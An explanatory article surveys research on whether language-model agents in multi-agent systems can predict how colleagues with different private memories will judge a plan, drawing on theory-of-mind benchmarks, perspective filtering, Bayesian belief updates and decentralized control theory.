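# Can language-model agents predict how other agents will judge a plan?

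## What an agent must know to predict another's verdict on a plan

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, chooses actions as well as words. The model produces only text, so the software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results to the model for its next decision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) counts tools, communication protocols and memory among the parts of the scaffolding, and describes organisations moving from single agents to groups of agents that work together.

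When one agent in a group proposes a next step, the others often have to accept it, reject it or score it. Knowing their verdict in advance would sometimes help the proposer, but it may not be able to predict that verdict, because the others may be judging from information it has never had.

Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they don't claim that human-like cognition produced it. Words like "believes", "remembers" and "judges" should be read as the same kind of shorthand when they describe software.

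### What the agents share and what each one keeps

A prompt can give a language model new information without changing the model itself. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of a prompt announcing that a company has a new chief executive. The model uses the fact while it is in the prompt, but the next user who asks gets the old answer. So an agent's information about its current task comes mostly from the text its scaffolding gives the model at that moment. Two agents that run on the same model can judge the same plan differently because they are given different text.

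Part of that text is common property. The *shared record* consists of the messages, evidence and role descriptions that all the agents can read, a role description being the text that tells the model which job it has. *Private memory* is what one agent has stored and the others cannot read. An agent's *information state* is everything its judgement draws on besides the shared record, which comes to its role description and its private memory. (The role description appears on both sides of this division: every agent can read it, but it steers only the agent whose role it describes.)

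The designer decides how much of each agent's memory stays private. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements. With local memory, each agent has its own store and shares knowledge only through messages. With shared memory, all agents read and write one store. A hybrid keeps each agent's task history private but shares the general procedures the team has distilled from experience. Wu and colleagues also give their agents a "transactive" memory, a record of who is good at what. An agent can use this record to decide which colleague should get a database task, but not to find out what that colleague remembers about yesterday's query.

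Agents keep some memories private partly because pooling everything creates other problems. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that isolated memories led to redundancy, fragmented context and a heavy load of messages. But it also finds that a shared store fills with clutter, agents interfere with each other when they write to it, and a naive design doesn't control who may read what. Some agents also work for different parties and have good reason to withhold information, as a buyer's agent does with the most it would pay. In the test environment of *Echoing* (2025), each agent has its own version of the conversation history, its own tool results and its own utility (a measure of how good an outcome is for it), and its counterpart can't read any of them.

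### Three agents and one plan

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that works roughly as follows. A Planner proposes steps, an Executor carries them out with search tools, and a Diagnoser checks whether each step achieved its purpose.

Suppose the agents need a particular report to answer a user's question. A catalogue search showed that the report exists and who published it, but an attempt to open it on the publisher's site returned nothing usable. (Wang and colleagues describe a real run of this kind, in which the Planner relied on a page at ScienceDirect, a site for journal articles, and the Executor got no content from it.) The Planner's new candidate plan is to fetch the report from the publisher's site.

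The Executor remembers both attempts. The Planner keeps only failures, and the Diagnoser keeps only successes. Each agent scores the plan from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Private memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | the failed fetch from the publisher's site | 2 |
| Executor | the catalogue search and the failed fetch | 2 |
| Diagnoser | the successful catalogue search | 4 |

The memory rules and the scale come from Wang and colleagues, but the scores are invented. On their scale, a coherent plan that uses the right tool and needs only small refinements gets a 4, while a relevant plan that relies on unstated assumptions or lacks details gets a 2. The Diagnoser sees no problem with the plan, since the report exists and the publisher has a site. The other two remember that this site returned nothing, so they see the plan as assuming that the page will open this time.

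The Diagnoser has no record of the failure, although it ruled the attempt a failure, because its memory rule later dropped the episode and the model has no other place to store it. The Planner can mark down a plan it drafted because drafting a plan does not yet mean endorsing it. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the Planner drafts nine candidates at a time and scores them afterwards.

A *verdict* is an agent's judgement of a plan, whether it takes the form of a score, a ranking, or acceptance or rejection. Write $r_j$ for the role description of agent $j$, $m_j$ for its private memory, $S$ for the shared record and $\pi$ for the plan. Then its verdict is

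$$v_j(\pi) = E(r_j, m_j, S, \pi),$$

where $E$ stands for the process of evaluation, that is, the model together with its scoring instructions. This follows the form that Wang and colleagues use. Their three agents all run on one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and apply one scale, so $E$ is the same for all of them and any difference between their verdicts has to come from $r_j$ and $m_j$. (Their model scores all the candidate plans in one call, so a plan's mark might also depend on its rivals. The formula ignores this.)

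A *verdict prediction* is agent $i$'s estimate of the verdict that agent $j$ would give:

$$\hat v_{i \to j}(\pi) = E(r_j, \hat m_{i \to j}, S, \pi).$$

Agent $i$ can read the role description, the shared record and the plan, but not $m_j$. It must use an estimate $\hat m_{i \to j}$ instead, either inferred from traces in the shared record or taken from its own memory, as Wang and colleagues have their agents do. When agents have private objectives, as in *Echoing*, $m_j$ also includes those objectives.

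The formula makes $E$ look simpler than it is. If the two agents run on different models, $i$ does not have $j$'s way of evaluating either, and uses its own instead. A model that picks its words partly at random can also give the same plan a 4 one time and a 3 the next, so even a perfect copy of $m_j$ would not determine the score. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this variation by turning off the randomness during scoring.

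Each of the three scores is an agent's assessment from partial information, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from the plan's feasibility given all the facts. The publisher's site, for example, may be back up without the agents knowing. The correct prediction of the Diagnoser's verdict is still 4, even if the full facts would justify a different score.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

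In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to see that these may differ from one's own. *Perspective-taking* is the closely related skill of working out how things look from someone else's position. In the standard illustration, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

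The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Predicting where she will look requires setting aside one's own knowledge of the box. Children under four mostly answer that she will look in the box. In the terms of the formula, the move is in the child's memory and the child has put it into Sally's. Similarly, the Planner knows about the failed fetch and the Diagnoser does not, so the Planner's prediction will go wrong unless it leaves the fetch out.

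*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews competing accounts of how people reason about other minds. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, which they use to form and test hypotheses about others. According to simulation theory, they run their own reasoning on the other person's beliefs and desires and use the result as their prediction. Cuzzolin favors simulation as a starting point. His second principle for a machine theory of mind is that an agent should use its own thinking process to simulate others when evidence is lacking.

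The formula for $\hat v_{i \to j}$ follows simulation theory, because agent $i$ runs its own evaluation on what it takes to be $j$'s inputs. Simulation works to the extent that the two minds work alike, so agents that share a model have an advantage that no two people have. But sharing a model doesn't give an agent its colleague's information, so it can reason exactly as the colleague does and still predict badly if it starts from the wrong memories.

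Large language models have been able to pass written versions of the Sally story for some years. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mind or Message?* that researchers then found that small changes of wording could make the models fail, even when the logic of the story stayed the same. Even a reliable pass would not show that a model can predict what Sally would think of a plan, because the test only requires it to predict where she will look.

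### Five different things to predict

Someone who answers "the basket" has predicted what Sally saw, what she believes, what she wants (the marble) and what she will do. The story is so simple that nobody needs to separate these predictions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) separates them by having a language model write an explicit model of another agent, with entries for what the agent can observe, what it might believe at the start, what its goals are and how much effort its actions take. The method connects these entries by assuming that the agent's beliefs are consistent with what it observes and that it pursues its goals efficiently. If either assumption fails, a correct answer about one entry is no longer a reliable guide to the next. The agent's verdict on a plan is yet another thing to predict, separate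 from these entries.

An agent predicting another's verdict must first distinguish what the other agent has seen from what it now believes. The Planner's memory of the failed fetch includes the Diagnoser's ruling on it, so the Planner can correctly say that the Diagnoser saw the attempt fail. But the Planner would be wrong to conclude that the Diagnoser now distrusts the publisher's site, because the Diagnoser has kept no trace of the episode. People usually remember what they see for a while, but whether an agent does depends on a rule in the scaffolding.

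In negotiations staged by Li and colleagues, agents predicted their partners' beliefs better than their partners' priorities. Pairs of agents, drawn from two model families, bargained over five issues, and each agent had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. Afterwards, an agent could name its partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It could say what the partner believed its own top priority to be 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were right only about half the time. The likely reason is that the partner formed those beliefs from a conversation both agents had read, whereas the partner's priorities were in a table the agent couldn't see.

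Knowing what another agent wants is also not enough to predict its verdict. All three agents in the example want the report found, but they disagree about the plan. In a negotiation, an agent can rank its partner's priorities correctly and still make an offer the partner rejects, because acceptance also depends on the partner's walk-away value, the total below which it prefers no deal.

In the first phase of the experiment in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a model receives an agent's memories and observations and predicts which of four actions the agent will probably take next. This is a reasonable test of prediction, but an agent's action can be a poor guide to its verdict. The Executor's job, for example, is to carry out whichever plan the system selects. A colleague may correctly predict that the Executor will try the publisher's site but wrongly infer that it thinks well of the plan,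 which it gave a 2.

An agent can also predict the right verdict from a wrong assumption about what its colleague knows. Suppose the Planner remembers only the failure and assumes the same of the Executor, which also remembers a success. The Planner predicts a 2, and the Executor does give a 2, because the success happens not to matter for this plan. It could matter a lot for a plan to search the catalogue again, and the same assumption would then produce a wrong prediction. A few correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what its colleague knows, and an agent that does understand this can still predict the wrong score.

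### What a system might use the predictions for

The most obvious use of predicting another agent's verdict is to avoid proposing plans it will reject. Dropping a hopeless plan before anyone tries it can save time. In Wang and colleagues' system, a call to the model takes about 3 seconds, while a Google search and the browsing that follows take about 80. Prediction has less of an advantage among cooperating agents, because asking another agent for its actual verdict also takes one call. It is more useful when asking is slow or the other agent has a reason not to answer honestly.

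A second use is deciding what to tell a colleague. According to Reid and colleagues, when agents model each other badly, they fail to pass on critical information or do not realise what to ask for and whom to ask. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent at a retailer tells two colleagues that demand for old games consoles is about to surge by 300%. One colleague orders a huge stock, assuming prices will not change. The other raises prices by 250%, and demand collapses as the consoles arrive. A message between the two would have prevented this, but an agent sends such a message only if it has some idea of what the other is assuming. Similarly, a Planner that expected a 4 from the Diagnoser, and knew why, would see that it should mention the failed fetch.

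Wang and colleagues want to use these predictions to catch plans that look good from only one position. They regard a plan as fragile if its scores vary a lot between agents with different information. The plan to fetch from the publisher's site is an example. On its own, the Diagnoser would approve it, but correctly predicting the other agents' scores of 2 would give it a reason to hesitate. Agreement is less informative, since agents that all lack the same fact will also agree. The Diagnoser, which most needs the warning, has the least evidence for predicting those scores. The failed fetch produced no evidence for the shared record, and the only attempt in the Diagnoser's own memory succeeded.

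## Reconstructing what the other agent knows from a shared record

The easiest way to approximate a colleague's private memory is to substitute the predictor's own, as the agents in Wang et al. do. Other methods trim the predictor's memory, write out who knows what, or assign probabilities to several memories the colleague might have. How well any of these methods can work depends on what reached the shared record.

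### Own-memory substitution

Wang and colleagues call their system EPC-AW, short for Epistemic Planning Calibration Agentic Workflow. It works in rounds, and each round produces an episode, made up of the plan, its outcome and the Diagnoser's ruling. If $H$ is the set of all episodes so far, the memory rules for the Executor, the Planner and the Diagnoser become

$$m_E = H, \qquad m_P = \{h \in H : h \text{ failed}\}, \qquad m_D = \{h \in H : h \text{ succeeded}\}.$$

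The shared record contains the user's question, the three role descriptions and a set of verified evidence. After a success, the system extracts an item of evidence from the outcome and adds it to this set. After a failure it adds nothing. (An appendix to the paper also lists the execution history as part of the shared memory. If that were right, every agent could look up every episode and there would be nothing to reconstruct. The formal definition and the pseudocode both leave the history out, so the appendix probably has a slip.)

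When agent $i$ predicts the verdict of agent $j$, it uses the information state

$$(r_j, \hat m_{i \to j}) = (r_j, m_i).$$

In *own-memory substitution*, the predictor uses its colleague's role description but keeps its own private memory, then scores the plan as if it were the colleague.

In the example, the plan is to fetch a report from the publisher's site. If the role descriptions make no difference to the scores, the six predictions are as follows.

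| Predictor | Colleague | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Executor | 2 | 2 |
| Planner | Diagnoser | 2 | 4 |
| Executor | Planner | 2 | 2 |
| Executor | Diagnoser | 2 | 4 |
| Diagnoser | Planner | 4 | 2 |
| Diagnoser | Executor | 4 | 2 |

Every prediction equals the predictor's own score. This must happen when roles don't matter, because the model gets the same memory, record and plan whether it is scoring the plan or predicting another agent's score. The two correct predictions are between agents that agreed. Roles may well matter in a real run. If one role description leads to stricter scoring, own-memory substitution can detect the resulting disagreement, but not a disagreement that comes from memory.

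The method therefore assumes that the two agents remember much the same things. This assumption fails for the Planner and the Diagnoser because their memories cannot share any episodes. If one agent's memory is used in place of the other's, every episode in it will be one that the other agent does not have.

Own-memory substitution takes little compute because it requires no inference about the colleague. Wang et al. count six evaluation calls a round for their three agents, which probably means that each agent makes one call to score the plans and another to predict both colleagues' scores. The calls can run in parallel, but token use roughly doubles, partly because the Planner drafts several plans instead of one. EPC-AW then uses the predictions to select a plan, and the full workflow improved task success. However, Wang et al. do not report how often the predicted scores matched the actual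 ones, even though the system computes both.

The system also adds short lessons to the Planner's memory, which starts as a list of failures. The Diagnoser writes one when the plan the Planner scores highest differs from the one the system selects. After the failed attempt to read a page on ScienceDirect, the lesson was to check other routes instead of assuming they would work. So even the Executor, which has the full history, lacks some of what the Planner has.

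### What the agents could recover

With the same materials the agents could often do better, though how much better depends on who is predicting whom.

The Executor has every episode with its ruling. If it also knows the memory rules, it can reconstruct the Diagnoser's memory exactly by deleting the failures. In the example, it would drop the failed fetch, keep the catalogue search, and correctly predict a 4. It can also reconstruct the Planner's memory, except for the lessons, by deleting the successes.

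The Planner has more to do when it predicts the Diagnoser. It must remove the failed fetch from its own memory, which leaves that memory empty, and then reconstruct the Diagnoser's successes from the shared record. The record contains evidence from the catalogue search confirming that the report exists and giving its publisher. The Planner can recover only this finding, not the whole episode, but that is enough to predict a 4 for this plan.

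The Diagnoser can't reconstruct what either of the other agents knows, because the failed fetch is in neither its own memory nor the record. It might still work out that something is missing. Each successful round adds one item of evidence, so if the Diagnoser knows that round 3 has begun and counts only one item, one of the two earlier rounds must have failed. It can't tell what failed, so the best it can do is consider several memories the Planner might have and judge how likely each one is.

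The Planner can recover what it needs to know about the Diagnoser from the shared record, but the Diagnoser can't do the same for the Planner because the record is designed to leave out failures. If it included a line such as "the publisher's site returned nothing", the Diagnoser could read that line but would also use it in its own verdict. The agents would then lose some of the difference in information that EPC-AW relies on to expose fragile plans.

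### Perspective filtering

*Perspective filtering* means deleting what the other agent hasn't seen, then predicting its verdict from what remains. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea for language models with a method called SimToM, and tested it on stories like the one about Sally and the marble. SimToM uses two prompts. The first gives the model the whole story and asks which events a character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the question about the character.

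On false-belief questions from ToMI, a collection of such stories, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 87.75%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 67.25% to 81%. The method didn't help every model, and Llama2-13b-chat fell from 39.25% to 35.5%. (Guessing would get 50%, but models could also decline to answer, which counted as wrong.)

Using separate prompts for the two steps matters. When Wilf and colleagues combined them in one prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 58.75%, worse than with no filtering. The events it was supposed to ignore were still in the prompt, and it often answered with the true state of the world.

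Wilf and colleagues also had people write the filtered stories. Given these, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly, both on ToMI and on a second collection, BigToM. With its own filtering, it had scored 70.5% on BigToM. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from working out what the character knew, rather than from reasoning about what followed. The results are from 2023, and the split between these errors may be different for newer models. They also cover beliefs and actions, not judgments of a plan.

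The Executor also needs to filter the record by the memory rule rather than by presence. In Sally's story, a character knows about an event if she was present. But the Diagnoser ruled on the failed fetch and kept no trace of it, so a filter based on presence would leave the failure in and predict a 2. Since each episode carries a ruling, a line of ordinary code could apply the memory rule without calling a model. If a colleague summarises its memories, or drops old ones when it runs out of room, a model has to guess what is left, which requires an extra call for each colleague.

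Filtering can only take information away. Wilf and colleagues tested cases where this isn't enough, using 30 questions based on real-world text such as blog posts. One asked why the writer's romantic interest hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly suggested that the person might have been busy with schoolwork. But it often made things up, and in one case it built a detailed perspective on a premise that appeared nowhere in the question. A Diagnoser told to take the Planner's perspective might likewise guess correctly that the fetch had failed, or it might invent a failure that never happened.

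### Tests with objects the agent could not see

Two studies from 2025 used a version of the Director task to test both the filtering and the guessing. Psychologists designed the original task for people. A director tells a participant which objects to move, but can't see all of them. If the director asks for "the small candle" and can't see the smallest one, the participant should pick the next smallest.

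*PerspAct* (Patania, Annese et al., 2025) and *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania et al., 2025) moved the task to a simulated household. A Director asks for an object, and a Matcher fetches it. The Matcher can move around, open containers and ask the Director questions. It ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and reasoned in text before each action. For five of the seven scenarios, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the Matcher's first pick was correct. Each scenario had five trials, so one trial accounts for 20 percentage points.

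| Scenario | What the agents can see at the start | Patania and colleagues | Annese and colleagues, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | Matcher sees both objects, Director only the target | 100% | 100% |
| Distractor | Matcher sees only the wrong object, Director only the target | 40% | 40% |
| Not That | Matcher sees only the wrong object, Director sees both | 0% | 0% |
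| Hidden | Director sees the target, Matcher sees no candidate | 100% | 100% |
| Far | Both see both objects, Matcher is nearer the wrong one | 0% | 20% |

In the perspective-taking scenario, the Matcher only has to rule out the object that the Director can't see, which leaves one object, and it got this right every time.

In the Distractor scenario, the same filter leaves nothing, because the Director can't see the object in front of the Matcher. The Matcher should infer that the target is somewhere else, but in three trials out of five it took the visible object. In Not That, the filter leaves the wrong object. The Matcher could avoid the mistake only by considering that the Director might be looking at something else, and it never did.

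Annese and colleagues conclude that the agent filters flawlessly but struggles to imagine what might be in a space it can't see. Their discussion counts Hidden among the scenarios where accuracy dropped, but their own results show a correct first pick in every trial. In that scenario the Matcher had no wrong object to grab, and it asked the Director a question. So a narrower reading fits the numbers better: the agent failed to consider unseen objects when a visible one already fitted the request. (Far is a different problem. Both agents see the same things there, and the Matcher should simply have asked which object was meant.)

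Annese and colleagues also gave the Matcher worked examples of good reasoning, built from a planning program's solutions, but these didn't consistently improve its performance. They suspect that their prompts didn't suggest strongly enough that unexplored areas might contain something relevant. They ran five trials per scenario on one fairly small model, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer agents would fail. But the Diagnoser is in a similar position to the Matcher in Not That. Its one memory fits the plan, so nothing prompts it to ask what else the Planner might know.

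### Belief tables

An agent can also keep a written account of who knows what. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), language-model agents played a cooperative text game and answered questions about mental states as they played. The agents planned badly because they lost track of long histories and made up facts about the state of the task. Using an explicit representation of their beliefs improved both their performance in the game and the accuracy of their inferences.

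In the example, the Executor could keep a table like this one.

| Fact | Planner | Executor | Diagnoser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue lists the report and names its publisher | knows, from the shared record | knows | knows |
| The publisher's site returned nothing | knows | knows | no longer has it |

To predict the Diagnoser's verdict, the Executor reads down the last column and leaves out the second fact. This works if the Executor witnesses the relevant events and knows what its colleagues store. Every round, the Executor has to update the table, whose size grows with the number of facts times the number of agents. Second-order beliefs, such as what the Planner believes the Diagnoser knows about the site, need more columns.

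A wrong entry can do lasting damage because the agent will later read it as a fact. The Diagnoser's table would also have no second row, because an agent can write "unknown" in a cell only if it has thought of the fact in that row. The Diagnoser could at most add a row for "one earlier attempt failed, details unknown", which wouldn't yet give it a score to predict.

### Putting probabilities on possible memories

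The Diagnoser needs probabilities to get from "details unknown" to a prediction. The standard theory starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it with each observation, and uses it to choose actions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends this to several agents by including models of the other agents in the state. In this framework, called the interactive POMDP, an agent is uncertain about both the world and the other agents' beliefs, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of both.

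Write $b(m)$ for the probability that the Diagnoser gives to the Planner having memory $m$. After it observes some trace $x$, the new probability is

$$b'(m) = \frac{P(x \mid m)\, b(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(x \mid m')\, b(m')}.$$

Suppose the Diagnoser has worked out that one earlier round failed. The publisher's site is one of several places where this could have happened, and the Diagnoser gives it a probability of 0.4. Then it looks at the Planner's nine candidate plans, which every agent receives for scoring. Only one of them uses the publisher's site, although the catalogue pointed there. The Diagnoser thinks such a list has a probability of 0.6 if the Planner remembers a failure at that site, and 0.2 if it remembers some other failure. (All these numbers are invented.)

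| Planner's possible memory | Before | Probability of the trace | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed fetch from the publisher's site | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Some other failure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.36, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. If the Planner would score the plan 2 with the first memory and 4 with the other, the Diagnoser should predict a 2 with probability two thirds and a 4 with probability one third. When the Diagnoser substituted its own memory for the Planner's, it made a single prediction of 4.

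This prediction averages about 2.7, but the Planner would not give that score with either memory, so it is better for the Diagnoser to keep the two possibilities separate. For example, if the system accepts plans that score 3 or more, the Diagnoser can predict a one in three chance that the Planner will accept.

The result depends mostly on the numbers 0.6 and 0.2, which the Diagnoser has to estimate. Since EPC-AW's agents share a model and the Planner drafts with some randomness, the Diagnoser could run the drafting prompt many times with each imagined memory and count how often it gets a list like the real one. Twenty runs for each memory would take forty calls, compared with one for own-memory substitution. If the two numbers turned out equal, the trace would leave the probability at 0.4. The update also divides all the probability among the imagined memories, even if the Planner's actual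 memory isn't one of them.

The full theory requires far more computation than this example. The Planner may have beliefs about the Diagnoser, including beliefs about what the Diagnoser believes about the Planner, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say that optimal solutions are therefore only "asymptotically computable", though approximations are possible. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, offer one that replaces the full distribution with a set of samples at each level of nesting. This makes the beliefs more manageable but doesn't reduce the number of possible policies. A Diagnoser predicting a score can probably stop at the first level, since the Planner's verdict on a fetch hardly depends on its beliefs about the Diagnoser, but a negotiator usually has to consider further levels.

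### Where the hypotheses come from

In a card game, the deck limits what the other players can hold. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (Yim, Chan and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to infer other players' hidden cards and strategies from their past moves. GPT-4-turbo's average game score rose from 1.26 to 1.39 with this step, and to 2.17 when it also considered what its opponents believed about its intentions. These scores measure success in the game, not the accuracy of the inferences. An agent's private memory isn't limited to a known set of possibilities as a hand of cards is, so someone has to propose what it might contain.

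Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, let the language model propose them. Their agent plays games such as a spatial version of rock, paper, scissors against opponents it hasn't met before. It writes a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy in plain language, predicts the opponent's next move from it, and then checks the prediction. Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which changes after every check:

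$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and $-1$ for a wrong one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3. When $V$ reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and plans with it. If $V$ starts at zero, successive correct predictions bring it to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it takes four in a row. A single mistake then drops it to about 0.23, and the agent needs three more correct predictions to get back over the line.

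Each round of this reasoning takes eight model calls with the default settings before the agent has validated a hypothesis, and only two afterwards. With GPT-4, the agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it was gathering information, and high once it had validated a hypothesis. Checking hypotheses also worked better than just generating them, because GPT-4 only sometimes found the right one by reasoning alone.

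The method assumes that what the agent is trying to learn stays the same long enough to be learned. An opponent who always plays rock will repeatedly confirm the right hypothesis. But the failed fetch might affect only one or two of the Planner's verdicts, and the agents would have moved on from the plan well before the Diagnoser had made four correct predictions. The Diagnoser would do better with a hypothesis about the memory rule, such as "the Planner remembers what went wrong", which is useful in every round. EPC-AW could supply the feedback, since each agent scores every plan, but the Diagnoser still couldn't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same scores.

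In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) return to a fixed list, in this case of skills such as plating or washing. Their agent plays a cooking game with an unfamiliar partner and tries to infer which skill the partner is currently using. It starts with probabilities based on the skills the partner seems to have used before. Then it multiplies each skill's probability by how likely the partner's observed actions would be under that skill, and rescales the results. This calculation takes little compute because it doesn't need a language model.

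To estimate how likely an action is, the agent would need to know what the partner sees and how the partner turns a skill into movements. Because it knows neither, Goel and colleagues use the agent's own observations and its own way of carrying out the skill. This is close to own-memory substitution, but within the Bayesian update. If the partner takes a longer route to avoid an obstacle that only the partner can see, the agent may conclude that the partner has changed skills.

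The agent identified its partner's skill correctly 79% of the time in an open kitchen, 71% in a ring-shaped one and 61% in a layout where neither player could manage alone. A comparison agent without the Bayesian update scored 78%, 71% and 60%. The update hardly improved the inference, but it did help the agent act on it. In the open kitchen, the share of decisions in which the agent inferred the right skill but chose an action that didn't complement it fell from 41% to 20% with the update. These figures are for GPT-4o, and they concern what a partner is doing, not how it would judge a plan.

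### Reasoning from the shared record alone

Control theory also has a way to stop the regress of beliefs about beliefs. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) consider several controllers that share part of their histories and keep the rest private. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the shared part. Because the right action may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each controller a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the controller might have. This turns the problem with many controllers into an equivalent problem with a single decision-maker.

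In EPC-AW, the evaluation function $E$ can serve as a prescription. All the agents use the same model and scale, so each can work out what score the Planner would assign given any memory it might have. The coordinator then estimates how likely each memory is from the shared record alone. Every agent can read the record and repeat this calculation. If they agree on the starting probabilities, they all reach the same belief about the Planner's memory without having to guess each other's beliefs.

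Reasoning from the record alone also keeps a predictor's private information out of its predictions. The Planner would find that the report exists and has a publisher, and would correctly predict a 4 from the Diagnoser. But the Executor would have to ignore a full history from which it could have recovered the Diagnoser's memory exactly. The Diagnoser gains little, since the record doesn't include the failed fetch.

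The theory suggests a compromise for that last problem. The overview *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) mentions variants for systems whose controllers share information with a delay. If EPC-AW added each failure to the record two rounds late, the agents would still disagree about recent attempts, but the Diagnoser would have to guess about only the last two rounds.

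## Predicting the verdict once the other agent's information is known

Suppose the Executor has reconstructed the Diagnoser's memory exactly. Its prediction can still be wrong, because the two agents may evaluate the same plan differently. If $E_i$ is the predictor's way of evaluating and $E_j$ the colleague's, the prediction and the verdict are

$$\hat v_{i \to j}(\pi) = E_i(r_j, m_j, S, \pi), \qquad v_j(\pi) = E_j(r_j, m_j, S, \pi).$$

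The inputs are now identical, so any remaining error comes from the difference between $E_i$ and $E_j$. The agents may have different standards for what deserves a 4. They may reason differently from the same facts, for example about whether a catalogue entry makes a successful fetch likely. They may also respond differently to the same role description. Given an instruction to check whether each step achieved its purpose, one model may start scoring harshly while another hardly changes its scores.

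### Copies of one model and different models

When both agents run on the same model, as in the system of Wang and colleagues, the Executor can make $E_i$ equal to $E_j$ by sending the model the Diagnoser's role description and memory, the shared record and the usual scoring instructions. With randomness turned off, the model should return the same score the Diagnoser would give. This is closer to running the Diagnoser's evaluation than to predicting it, and it takes one model call, the same as asking the Diagnoser.

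The match depends on copying the whole prompt, which contains all nine candidate plans and nothing from the Executor's memory. Sharing a model therefore guarantees a correct prediction only when the predictor reruns the same evaluation.

If the Diagnoser runs on a different model, the Executor can only run its own model on the Diagnoser's inputs, which may produce a different verdict. Making the Executor more capable doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models estimated where a character with a false belief would look for an object. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100% to the place where the character believed it was. GPT-4o gave that place 43% in one condition and about 77% in another. A GPT-5 agent that assumed a GPT-4o agent reasoned the same way would expect correct answers that GPT-4o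 often doesn't give.

### From what someone knows to a judgement

A model can also work out what someone knows and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould (the mental-state question) and predicts whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould (the behaviour question). For the judgement question, the model is told that she paid and judges whether that was reasonable.

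Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. Guessing would get 50% on each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which were added in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
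| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, far more often than guessing would. It judged characters like Mary by what the reader knows, even though it could say that the characters didn't know it. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably prevent this. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned as if the neighbour might know about the snake and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control.

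Gu and colleagues also put the model's own answer to the mental-state question into the prompt. With this reminder, Claude-3.5-Sonnet reached 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement.

The mental-state scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A habit of answering "no" might explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. But GPT-5 also scored almost perfectly in the workshop experiment, where it had to give probabilities, so its trouble with judgements probably arises after it has worked out what the character knows.

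Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. When they showed it an answered question from the same family of scenarios, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% and its judgement score fell to 14.0%. So a model can get better at predicting what someone will do while getting worse at judging it. (Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% for the same model's judgements, so the testing procedure also has a large effect.)

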